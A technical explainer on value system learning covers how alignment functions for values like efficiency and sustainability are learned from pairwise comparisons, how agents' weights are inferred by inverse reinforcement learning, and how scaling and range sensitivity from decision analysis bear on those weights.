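# Learning what promotes each value and how much each value matters to an agent

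## What groundings and weights are, and why they are learned separately

Value system learning is the task of working out from data what a set of values means in a practical setting and how much each value matters to a given person. It is part of research on value alignment, which aims to make artificial agents act in line with human values. For example, a navigation app that picks routes for a traveller needs a measure, called a grounding, of how much each route promotes values such as comfort or a clean environment. It also needs numbers, called weights, that describe how the traveller trades these values off against each other.

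Engineers can write down both groundings and weights by hand, but the values they are given are usually described vaguely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 172 articles in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and note that guidelines for AI too often state values in unspecific language. Developers then have to interpret the words in context, and may do so inconsistently. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a Google Research review of 94 papers, reports that researchers also often pursue value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values.

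One way to avoid this problem is to learn the meanings from examples. A group at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid has developed a formulation that separates a value's meaning from its importance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents it in full.

### The definitions, with two routes

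A value label is the name of a value, such as comfort or safety, before it has a meaning in a domain. An alignment function gives the label that meaning by assigning each option a numerical score, which is higher the more the option promotes the value. The options might be routes in route choice, or the outcomes of policies in government. A grounding is the set of alignment functions, one for each value, so it gives every option a list of scores that are the same whoever is choosing.

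The agent comes in with the weights. A weight is the number by which an agent multiplies the score for one value before adding up the results. Weights are non-negative and usually sum to 1. With m values, alignment functions A₁ to Aₘ and weights w₁ to wₘ, the total for an option e is

total(e) = w₁ · A₁(e) + w₂ · A₂(e) + … + wₘ · Aₘ(e)

The totals put the options in order, possibly with ties, and this ranking is the agent's value system.

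Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a driver choosing between a route through the city centre and the highway. The value labels are efficiency and sustainability. The efficiency score is the negative of the travel time, and the sustainability score is the negative of the fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. The city route is quicker, but it is congested and burns more fuel. For this driver, efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability.

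| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total at weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway wins, although the city route is better on the value the driver cares about more. A model that applied values strictly in order of importance would have chosen the city route. With weights, a large advantage on a minor value can make up for a small loss on a major one. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which counts double, for a weighted lead of 0.6, but it trails by 0.8 on sustainability. It would win only if the driver weighted efficiency more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as heavily as sustainability.

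An observer who knows the scores and sees the driver take the highway can use the same arithmetic to conclude that the ratio of the weights is at most about 2.7. Without the scores, the observer couldn't infer anything about the weights from the choice. The limit would also change if the scores were different or were expressed in different units.

Only the ranking of options counts as the value system, so weights of 2 and 1 are equivalent to weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which change the totals but not the order. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines a grounding as one ranking per value, and alignment functions as numerical representations of those rankings. Many sets of numbers fit the same ranking, but an agent multiplies those numbers by its weights and adds the results. Two sets of alignment functions can therefore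 agree on the ranking for every single value and still produce different overall rankings, even with the same weights.

### Trajectories, comparisons and behaviour

A driver does not choose a route in one go but turn by turn. Researchers model such chains of decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. In the road example a state is a stretch of road in one direction, and an action is the choice of the next stretch at the junction. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here a whole trip. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The formulation has one reward function for every value, and the score of a trajectory τ for a value v is the sum along the way:

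A_v(τ) = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ)

If the city route consisted of three stretches with efficiency rewards of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, its efficiency score would be their sum, −1.8. Weighting the final scores gives the same total as weighting the rewards on each stretch and then adding. So each agent has its own single reward function, the weighted sum of the rewards for the separate values, and methods designed for one reward can be applied to it.

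Asking people to put a number on every option for every value is a heavy demand, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. It is easier to ask which of two journeys is more comfortable. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for such pairwise comparisons, links the answers to scores. If A is the alignment function for the value in question, the probability that a person judges option a to promote it more than option b is

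P(a over b) = exp(A(a)) / (exp(A(a)) + exp(A(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards 1 or 0 as the gap between the scores widens. For the two routes above, the model ranks the city route ahead on efficiency with probability 0.57 and the highway route ahead on sustainability with probability 0.69. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. To learn the alignment function, an algorithm adjusts it until the predicted probabilities match the comparisons that people made. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula in their 2026 article but interpret the result as a degree of preference, so 0.57 means that the city route is slightly better on efficiency and 0.95 would mean that it is much better.

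Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem begins with the trajectories of an agent assumed to act well by its own standards, and searches for a reward function that explains them. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If an agent always picks action a when b and c are also available, any reward function that ranks a highest explains this, however it orders b and c. Algorithms need a further criterion to choose among them. The problem is easier when the agent's reward has to be a weighted sum of rewards that the researcher already has, because only the weights are unknown.

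### The two tasks and their assumptions

The learning problem has two parts. Value grounding learning is learning an alignment function for each value from comparisons about that value alone. Value system identification is finding each agent's weights from its choices, with the grounding held fixed. In a road network, the first task is to learn how efficient and how sustainable each stretch of road is, and the second is to find weights that would explain the trips a particular driver makes.

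The formulation assumes that a list of value labels already exists, drawn from a survey or from texts, for example, that experts can supply comparisons for each value, and that the agents' choices can be observed. It also assumes that the grounding is shared, meaning that one set of alignment functions can represent everyone's understanding of the values acceptably well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues find this plausible in parts of medicine, for values such as autonomy or beneficence, but concede that people can disagree about what a value like fairness requires.

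A trajectory's score has to be the sum of the scores of its steps. This suits travel time and fuel, but it fits badly when the value of a trip depends on more than its separate parts, as when each extra hour of driving is more tiring than the last. A model can represent that only if its states record how long the driver has been on the road. Transport researchers have long made similar simplifications. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) argues that existing link-by-link models are limited partly because they assume linear relationships and features that add up over road links. It proposes a more flexible neural network, tested on taxi data from Shanghai.

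Weights must combine the scores linearly. Values can therefore compensate for each other, as in the highway example. Agents who want to see a value demoted are ruled out, because an agent can at most ignore a value. Linear weights also generally can't represent thresholds, such as a traveller's refusal to take any trip above a certain fuel consumption, however much time it would save. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose linear weights in 2025 to keep value systems simple and interpretable.

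The final and boldest assumption is that agents choose by their values, and other considerations only break ties. It treats choice as adding up good consequences, with no separate place for duties or virtues, and few people would recognise their own deliberation in it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this, but hypothesise that such a model can represent the outcomes of human deliberation closely enough, even if it misdescribes the reasoning. They leave testing this in real-world settings to later work.

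### Reasons for separating the tasks

The main argument for learning the grounding separately is that it makes agents comparable. If one driver has a weight of 0.7 on sustainability and another has 0.3, the weights can be compared only if sustainability means the same thing for both drivers. If each driver had a private alignment function, the second might care just as much as the first but count different things as sustainable. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a consensual grounding as necessary for interpreting and comparing value systems.

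Learning groundings and weights separately also makes the result easier to interpret, and an experiment with real choices gives an idea of how much predictive accuracy this sacrifices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used data on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The researchers used the routes' attributes to compare them on one value at a time, counting a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. As a baseline, they fitted a plain reward model to the choices without considering values. It reproduced about 96% of the travellers' overall preferences, a measure called representativeness. Its coherence, the share of one-value comparisons it reproduced, was around 50% or lower for every value, which is no better than chance, so the model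 predicted people's choices without usefully explaining them.

When the researchers required the scores to keep their intended meanings and fitted one set of weights for all travellers, coherence rose to 100%, but representativeness fell by fifteen percentage points to about 81%. Both models treated the travellers as a single agent, so differences between people cannot explain the drop. The researchers attributed it to preferences that are more complex than a linear weighting of a few simple values. The drop is considerable, and whether it is acceptable depends on the use. The plain model is the better choice for someone who only wants to forecast ticket sales, but it cannot help someone explain a recommendation in terms of comfort and cost.

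A more practical reason is that each task can use the data that suit it. Comparisons about a single value can come from domain experts, and they cover poor options as well as good ones. Behaviour is often easier to collect for individual agents, but it mostly shows the options those agents like best. Either source can also be replaced without changing the other task. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a case where the grounding comes from questionnaires and an algorithm still infers the weights from observed choices. Learning the two separately also takes less data. Everybody's comparisons contribute to one grounding, which may be a large neural network, while learning the weights of an agent with three values takes only enough choices to determine two of them, since the weights have a fixed sum.

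### Where the formulation comes from

The phrase "value learning" comes from discussions of superintelligent machines. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued that nobody could write down a goal that covers everything people care about, and that a powerful system would push whatever the goal omits to extremes. A machine built to maximise signs of happiness might fill the world with animatronic figures that mimic smiling people. Soares proposed training systems on labelled examples instead, much as engineers train a program to recognise cats, and described how such training could go wrong. The labels in this proposal rate whole outcomes. Other work introduced the division into separate values, each with its own meaning and importance.

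Part of it came from research on systems in which people and software agents interact. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divided the work into three steps: identifying the values relevant to a context, estimating how each person prioritises them, and aggregating these priorities into a social consensus. The second step corresponds closely to learning weights. None of the steps involves learning what promotes a value, a gap that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out in their work on societies of agents.

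The two-stage formulation fills this gap. *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2024 workshop, first proposed learning value groundings and then identifying the value systems of individual agents. It used inverse reinforcement learning for both stages, so it learned even the groundings from behaviour, using trips that were each optimal for one value. The 2026 article still uses inverse reinforcement learning for the weights but learns the groundings from pairwise comparisons, because optimal trips don't show how the other options rank. *VACS* (2026), a framework for groups of reasoning AI agents, has since used the same combination outside route choice. It fits a Bradley-Terry model for each value and then infers each agent's weights from records of its past reasoning.

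## Learning a grounding from comparisons made one value at a time

Observed behaviour doesn't show how the options that agents reject compare with each other, so a grounding learned from it can be badly wrong. Suppose that drivers who care only about efficiency always take route a, and drivers who care only about sustainability always take route b. Their trips show that a is the most efficient route and b the most sustainable, but not whether a third route, c, is a close second on both values or a distant one.

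That information may be essential for explaining the choices of a driver who cares about both values. Suppose the true efficiency scores are 0 for a, −0.5 for c and −2 for b, and the true sustainability scores are 0 for b, −0.5 for c and −2 for a. With weights of one half each, a and b both total −1 and c totals −0.5, so this driver takes c. A grounding that put c at −1.9 on both values would fit the other drivers' trips just as well, but then no weights could explain why anyone would take c.

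People can compare b with c as easily as they can compare either with a, so the comparisons Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use can fill this gap.

### From comparisons to a reward function

The algorithm deals with one value at a time. For efficiency, it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect pairs of trajectories, poor ones as well as good ones.
2. For each pair, τ and τ′, someone supplies a label y between 0 and 1. A label of 0.5 means that both trajectories promote efficiency equally, and a label close to 1 means that τ promotes it much more.
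3. A neural network takes in features of each state and action, such as the fuel consumption and travel time on a stretch of road, and outputs a reward. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its score.
4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted label p.
5. The algorithm measures how far the predictions are from the labels in a small batch of pairs, adjusts the network to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch.

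For the next value, the algorithm starts again with new labels and a new network. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For n labelled pairs it is

L = −(1/n) · Σ [ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Each term is smallest when p equals y. In the earlier example, the city route scored −1.8 on efficiency and the highway −2.1, which gives a label of 0.57. An untrained network that scores both routes equally predicts 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is p − y, here −0.07, so the algorithm widens the gap in favour of the city route. If the network predicted 0.7, the algorithm would narrow it. The adjustments stop when the gap is 0.3, whatever the two scores are. (The pseudocode in the article omits the minus sign in front of the sum, so anyone implementing it should follow the formula for the loss.)

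A label applies to a whole trajectory, but the network has to produce a reward for every step. One comparison between two trips doesn't show which stretches of road made the difference. Working out what each stretch contributed requires comparisons among many trips that overlap in different ways.

### Sources of comparisons

The simplest labels record which of two trips promotes a value more, but not by how much. In their work on societies of agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. If the label is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the trips' learned scores grows, so the size of that gap depends on the design of the network and the length of training. This becomes a problem once an agent's weights combine several values.

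Coherence also ignores size, so a grounding can reach 100% and still exaggerate every small difference.

Pooling answers from many people does not reliably recover the size of a difference, because it measures the share of people who agree. If 57 out of 100 people judged the city route more efficient, the label would be 0.57, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest aggregating the preferences of several agents in some such way. But everyone can see that a 30-minute trip is more efficient than a 31-minute one, so this trivial difference would get a label of 1. Pooling works better for values such as comfort, where people hesitate more over close cases.

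The 2026 article instead requires a graded label for the size of the difference. A gap of 5 between two scores corresponds to a label of 0.993 and a gap of 6 to a label of 0.998, and no human judge could reliably tell these apart. Where such precise labels are unavailable, the article proposes that people rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and that these ratings replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 then give a label of 0.73, and ratings of 5 and 1 give 0.98.

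Ratings are much easier to collect, but using them means assuming that every step on the scale represents the same amount of the value. The label also depends on how many points the scale has. Someone who gives two trips 4 and 3 out of five might give them 8 and 6 out of ten, and the label would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 although the judgement had not changed.

Engineers can also derive comparisons from measured features instead of asking people, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with the Swiss train data. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval between trains, so the researchers' rule for comfort did not rank them. The model's comfort scores were unconstrained in those cases, and there was nothing to check them against. The perfect coherence in that experiment therefore shows that the network recovered the rule, but not whether travellers share this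 idea of comfort.

### Asking medical professionals

A more direct approach is to ask the people whose understanding of a value matters. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe trying this in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* for four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They began with several months of discussions with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. This produced a list of relevant facts about patients, such as frailty, pain and expected survival, but it was slow and captured the views of only three people.

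The researchers then designed a questionnaire study with ten doctors and nurses. They start from 75 real cases and look for those in which an action might promote one principle and demote another, because these should be the most informative. By varying the relevant facts, they aim to produce 150 realistic cases. The study has two phases:

- In the first phase, each participant reads 15 cases, including the diagnosis, and predicts how a given action would change the patient's condition.
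- In the second phase, each participant reads 45 different cases, which show the patient's condition before and after the action but not the diagnosis. For each principle, the participant answers that the action promoted it, demoted it or did not affect it, or that they don't know. Three people judge every case.

A search algorithm then looks for an arithmetic formula that reproduces the answers. It builds candidates from the facts about the patient, whole numbers and the four basic operations, and penalizes each operation to favor simpler formulas. A doctor could read and dispute the resulting alignment function, which is hardly possible with a neural network, but this method covers a much narrower range of functions. The paper describes the design and reports no answers from participants.

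Asking whether an action promotes or demotes a value shows which side of a neutral point the action falls on, whereas a pairwise comparison shows only which of two options is better, and both could be bad. But if two actions both promote beneficence, the answers don't show which promotes it more. Asking both kinds of question would therefore give more information than asking either kind alone.

The medical cases also show that some values fit the formulation badly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define beneficence and non-maleficence by the change in the patient's condition, so scoring an outcome makes sense. Autonomy instead depends on whether the staff informed the patient, respected the patient's wishes and avoided pressure, whatever the outcome. A reward function could still represent this if the states and actions recorded those facts. Justice is harder, because judging it requires knowing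 how the hospital treated similar patients. The researchers found no variables for it to include in the questionnaire. A comparison of two trajectories for a single patient would also lack information about similar patients.

### What a set of comparisons determines

With exact graded labels, it is possible to prove how much the comparisons reveal. Let R be the true reward function for a value and R̂ the learned one, and let R(τ) be the sum of the rewards along a trajectory τ. Proposition 1 of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applies when the labels follow exactly from R, the learned function minimises the loss, and a chain of comparisons connects every trajectory in the data with every other. Then there is one constant C such that

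R̂(τ) = R(τ) + C for every trajectory τ in the data

The proof works because an exact label gives the difference between two scores, and these differences add up along a chain of comparisons. If trip 1 beats trip 2 by 0.3 and trip 2 beats trip 3 by 0.5, then trip 1 beats trip 3 by 0.8, even if nobody compared them directly. The constant doesn't change any weighted ranking, because it is added to all the scores for a value (Proposition 2). If the data fell into two groups with no comparison between them, each group would have its own constant, and the scores of trips from different groups would not be comparable.

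A chain needs surprisingly few comparisons. For 2,500 trajectories, 2,499 well-placed comparisons are enough, although there are more than three million possible pairs.

The assumptions are strong, however. The network must be able to represent the true reward function, and training must reach the lowest possible loss. Yes-or-no answers don't satisfy the condition on labels. The result also covers only the total rewards of trajectories in the data. If two stretches of road always occur together, the comparisons determine the sum of their rewards but not the reward of each.

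Proposition 3 goes beyond the trajectories in the data, at the cost of a further assumption. It requires rewards that are linear in p features of the state and action:

R(s, a) = θ₁ · φ₁(s, a) + … + θₚ · φₚ(s, a)

A square matrix can be built from p + 1 trajectories, where each row lists one trajectory's p feature totals followed by a 1. If this matrix has rank p + 1, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, then exact labels for all pairs of these trajectories determine the reward function completely, so R̂ equals R for every state and action, including those that appear in none of the trajectories.

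The number comes from counting equations, since p + 1 trajectories provide p independent gaps, just enough to solve for p unknown coefficients. With three features, such as fuel, discomfort and travel time, four trips can be enough if they are well chosen. If fuel consumption were the same multiple of travel time on all four trips, we couldn't tell which of the two features accounts for a higher score.

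Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present p + 1 comparisons as a best case. They expect real datasets to need many more, because nobody knows beforehand whether the reward is linear in the available features or which trajectories to compare.

### Two simulated environments

To test the algorithm, the researchers used two environments in which they knew the true reward functions.

Firefighters simulates a fire in a high-rise building. The two values are professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at high risk). A state consists of five features: the intensity of the fire (five levels), the number of occupants (five levels), whether the equipment is ready, whether knowledge of the building is good or poor, and the firefighter's health (four levels). This makes 400 states, with five actions in each. The accepted manuscript gives 1,200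 states and seven actions, but the published article corrects these figures. The manuscript also mentions actions for going upstairs and downstairs, so the larger figures probably belong to an earlier version with several floors.

The rewards come from a table of rules:

| Action | Condition | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | People are present | 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
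| Contain the fire | The fire is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | Burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | Burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building, earns −1 on both values, and so does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

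Roadworld is a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and their rewards are the negatives of fuel consumption, discomfort and travel time, respectively. The researchers set these three quantities by multiplying a segment's length by a fixed number for its type of road. The numbers for fuel, discomfort and time are 12, 30 and about 14 for a primary road, and 20, 1 and about 67 for a residential street. Comfort here therefore means slow roads, which is a possible but not obvious reading of the word. The researchers then rescaled the quantities so that the three values had similar ranges.

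### How accurate the learned groundings were

The researchers generated trajectories by simulating agents that took random actions most of the time and otherwise acted on the value in question. This gave them many mediocre trajectories to learn from. They sampled 10,000 comparisons from 9,000 trajectories in Firefighters, and 7,000 from 2,500 trajectories in Roadworld. They chose the pairs so that a chain connected the batches, as Proposition 1 requires, and ran each experiment ten times.

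The test used 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and applied the same weights to the true and the learned grounding. A pair counted as correct if the same trajectory came out better under both groundings, or if the two tied under both. The algorithm didn't have to infer any weights, so the test measured only errors in the grounding.

In Roadworld, the learned and true groundings agreed on 100% of the pairs for all ten combinations of weights. In Firefighters, average agreement ranged from 98.7% when only proximity counted to 99.5% when only professionalism counted.

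The perfect score in Roadworld is less impressive because the task was easy. The network received fuel, discomfort and time as its three inputs, and the true reward for each value was one of them. The network was a single linear layer whose three coefficients had to be non-negative and add up to 1, so learning what sustainability meant only required putting all the weight on the fuel input. This is close to the ideal situation in Proposition 3, and the experiment used thousands of comparisons, although four trips could have been enough.

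Firefighters is a harder test because the effect of a feature depends on the action. When the equipment is ready, the professionalism of aggressive suppression rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but that of preparing equipment falls from 0.5 to −1. A linear model would fail because no single coefficient for "equipment ready" can produce both changes. The researchers used a network with three hidden layers, which had to learn these rules from the totals of 50-step trajectories. It also had to learn which actions would incapacitate the firefighter, because its inputs were only the current state and action. The rewards it learned for individual steps were visibly less accurate than in Roadworld.

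Proposition 3 would not have applied to Firefighters even with linear rewards. All its trajectories have the same length, so adding a fixed amount to the reward for every step would raise all the totals equally and change none of the labels. In the experiment, the network's design resolved this ambiguity by restricting the output to between −1 and 1, exactly the range of the true rewards. An engineer working with a real value would not know the range in advance.

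Agreement may also be lower than these figures on the comparisons that matter most. Two random trajectories often differ a great deal, which makes them easy to rank. An agent that acts well chooses among good options that are closer together, so a small error in the scores is more likely to reverse their order. Errors on individual steps can also partly cancel out in a long trajectory's total, so high agreement on totals doesn't guarantee accurate rewards for each step.

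### Labels from a formula instead of people

The main limitation of both tests is that the researchers calculated every label from the true reward function, to full precision, instead of having people make the comparisons. The results show that the algorithm can recover a reward function from ideal data, but not how well it would do with real experts' answers.

Real people would make mistakes in their answers and contradict each other and themselves. Mistakes matter more when the data contain few comparisons beyond the minimum, because errors in the gaps accumulate along a chain. Firefighters had only about a thousand more comparisons than a chain through 9,000 trajectories requires. Using a network helps somewhat, because it fits one set of rewards to all the comparisons at once, so many random errors average out, though mistakes that most people share would not.

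The tests also can't show whether a reward function captures what people mean by a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuation as less professional when firefighters know little about the building, but their formula instead subtracts 0.1 when knowledge is good. The difference is small and probably a slip, but an algorithm that learned the formula perfectly would reproduce it and score 100%.

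Collecting thousands of comparisons from experts would also be expensive, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard the limited supply of such data as the method's main drawback. They want to make the method less demanding, and expect later work to need active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about. They also warn that a biased choice of participants, or a chance correlation in the data, could cause the method to associate a value with the wrong feature. If the fast routes in a set of examples all happened to use little fuel, a network trained on yes-or-no answers about sustainability might learn to reward speed.

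## Putting the groundings on a common scale

Even a grounding that links every value to the right features leaves open how large its scores should be. Weights depend on this, because an agent's choices reflect each weight only through its product with a score. For any positive number b,

w · A(e) = (w · b) · (A(e) / b)

Dividing all the scores for one value by b and multiplying its weight by b leaves every total the same, so the agent's choices don't change either. An observer therefore can't tell which set of scores and weights is right, however much behaviour they collect.

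The driver who gave efficiency twice the weight of sustainability chose the highway, which totaled −5.4, over the city, which totaled −5.6. If an engineer measured fuel in a unit twice as large, every sustainability score would halve.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability, halved | Total at weights 2 and 1 | Total at weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.6 | −2.8 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −0.6 | −4.8 | −2.7 |

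With the old weights, the model wrongly predicts that the driver will take the city route. Doubling the weight on sustainability gives 2 and 2, which is equivalent to 1 and 1, and the model predicts the highway again. The weights now imply that the two values are equally important instead of one being twice as important as the other, although the driver still takes the same road for the same reasons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this pair of routes to warn that weights need careful interpretation, because the totals depend on the units of the alignment functions.

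The choice of unit doesn't harm predictions as long as an algorithm infers the weights from choices using the same scores, because it will find weights that compensate for the unit. The weights may not be able to compensate for other errors, such as a badly placed score for a middling option. The unit causes problems when the weights come from a questionnaire or from a study with a different grounding, or when someone reads them as a description of what the driver cares about.

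### One stretch factor for all values

Proposition 2 of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gives a condition under which a learned grounding can replace the true one with no change in the weights. If Âᵢ is the learned alignment function for value i and Aᵢ the true one, the condition is

Âᵢ(τ) = b · Aᵢ(τ) + Kᵢ for every value i and trajectory τ, with b > 0

Each value can have its own constant Kᵢ, but all the values must share the stretch factor b. To see why this is enough, multiply by the weights and add up:

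learned total(τ) = b · true total(τ) + (w₁ · K₁ + … + wₘ · Kₘ)

The part in brackets is the same for every trajectory, and multiplying by a positive number preserves the order, so both groundings rank all trajectories the same way.

The constant applies once to each whole trajectory. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every stretch of road would raise the score of a ten-stretch trip by 1 and that of a twenty-stretch trip by 2, which could change the ranking. The factor b preserves rankings but changes the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula produces. Applied to the driver's totals, which differ by 0.2, the formula would give the highway a probability of 0.55. With b = 10, the gap would be 2 and the probability 0.88.

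Exact graded labels satisfy the condition with b = 1, because the formula behind them has a built-in unit. For every value, a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a label of 0.73. The common scale thus comes from whoever supplies the labels, who must mean the same thing by 0.73 when judging comfort as when judging efficiency. In the simulations, this was true by construction. Yes-or-no labels have no such unit, so each value can end up with its own stretch factor.

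Suppose the efficiency scores are correct but the sustainability scores are k times their true size. The model then picks the city route for drivers who weight efficiency more than 2.7 · k times as heavily as sustainability, when the correct threshold is 2.7. With k = 0.5, it picks the wrong route for exactly those drivers whose ratio lies between about 1.3 and 2.7. Our driver, at 2 to 1, would still get the right route with any k above 0.75. But Proposition 2 has to hold for all possible weights, and any k other than 1 gives the wrong route for some of them.

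Human raters can easily produce unequal factors. Imagine that several people rate a large set of routes from 1 to 5 and that, for each value, they give the worst route a 1, the best route a 5 and space the rest evenly. Travel times in the set run from 1 to 3 and fuel costs from 1 to 5. One unit of time then changes the rating by two points, and one unit of fuel changes it by only one. The city route gets average ratings of 3.4 for efficiency and 4.0 for sustainability, and the highway gets 2.8 and 4.8. With a weight of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, the city route wins by 10.8 to 10.4, the same mistake as before. Coherence would be perfect, so researchers could not use it to detect the mistake.

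### Weights and ranges in decision analysis

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting objectives, have studied this problem since the 1970s. They speak of attributes, such as price or safety, instead of values. In multi-attribute value theory, which Keeney and Raiffa developed in a 1976 book, each attribute has a value function that runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and an option's total is the weighted sum. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) call the weights "scaling constants" in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The term fits because each weight measures how much it is worth to go from an attribute's worst level to its best, so a wider range requires a larger weight.

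For a driver with only two routes, efficiency ranges from −2.1 to −1.8 and sustainability from −2.0 to −1.2. When both values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the city route scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, and the highway scores the reverse. Multiplying each old weight by the width of its range gives 2 · 0.3 = 0.6 for efficiency and 1 · 0.8 = 0.8 for sustainability, which become 0.43 and 0.57 when normalized to sum to 1. Sustainability now has the larger weight, and the driver still takes the highway.

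People who simply state how important an attribute is may not have its range in mind. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on offer cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches each attribute to a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 10 for price and wins with a total of 7.0. The most expensive, an Accord, gets 0 for price and a total of 3.0, although it is the best car in every other respect and costs only $200 more. (Monat prints 0.3, but the scores and weights give 3.0.) If the buyer had a range of $8,000 in mind when giving price a weight of 0.7, the correct weight for a range of $200 is about 0.18, and the Accord wins easily.

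Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. The person imagines an option at the worst level on every attribute and says which attribute they would most like to move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings relative to it. Our driver would imagine a route with a travel time of 2.1 and a fuel cost of 2.0. They would give 100 points to cutting the fuel cost to 1.2 and 75 to cutting the travel time to 1.8. Dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43, the same as above.

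### How well people adjust for the range

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested whether people change the weight they give an attribute when its range changes. The study obtained weights through a direct ratio method, in which people compare the importance of attributes, and a regression procedure, which infers weights from judgements of whole options. With both methods, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires, though the weights from the regression procedure came closer to it.

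To measure the shortfall, von Nitzsch and Weber developed a range sensitivity index. It expresses a weight w as odds, w/(1 − w), and divides the change in odds people made by the change the new range required. An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. According to Monat, their index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. At that mean, the car buyer would lower the weight on price from 0.70 to just over 0.6, whereas the correct weight is 0.18.

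The index depends heavily on how the analyst asks about importance. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that the more a task makes people compare gains on one attribute with gains on another, the more they take ranges into account. An index of 0.62 isn't always enough, because it would leave the car buyer with a weight of 0.51 on price, and the Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

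Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, also found hardly any adjustment, but interpreted this more charitably. They concluded that people judge importance against a range of plausible options they have in mind. If so, people's answers are meaningful, and the analyst only has to find out which range they were using. Von Nitzsch and Weber did not find weights based on such an intuitive range any better, though Monat objects that the two never asked people what they considered the extremes to be.

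Two-stage learning avoids part of this problem because it infers weights from choices instead of asking people how important each value is. The regression procedure also starts from whole options, and it did better than direct questions, which is mildly encouraging. But range neglect still makes the weights harder to check. If an engineer shows our driver weights of 0.43 for efficiency and 0.57 for sustainability and asks whether they look right, the driver may well say no, because efficiency feels more important in general. The weights and the driver's answer could both be correct, because they are on different scales.

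### What choices can determine

How much can a person's ranking of whole options reveal without any numerical ratings? Debreu in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964 answered this with the theory of additive conjoint measurement. Suppose that a sum of terms, one for each attribute, represents the ranking:

total(e) = u₁(e) + u₂(e) + … + uₘ(e)

If the ranking meets certain conditions and the attributes vary finely enough, these terms are almost unique. Any other set of terms that represents the same ranking as a sum has the form

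uᵢ′(e) = b · uᵢ(e) + Kᵢ, with b > 0

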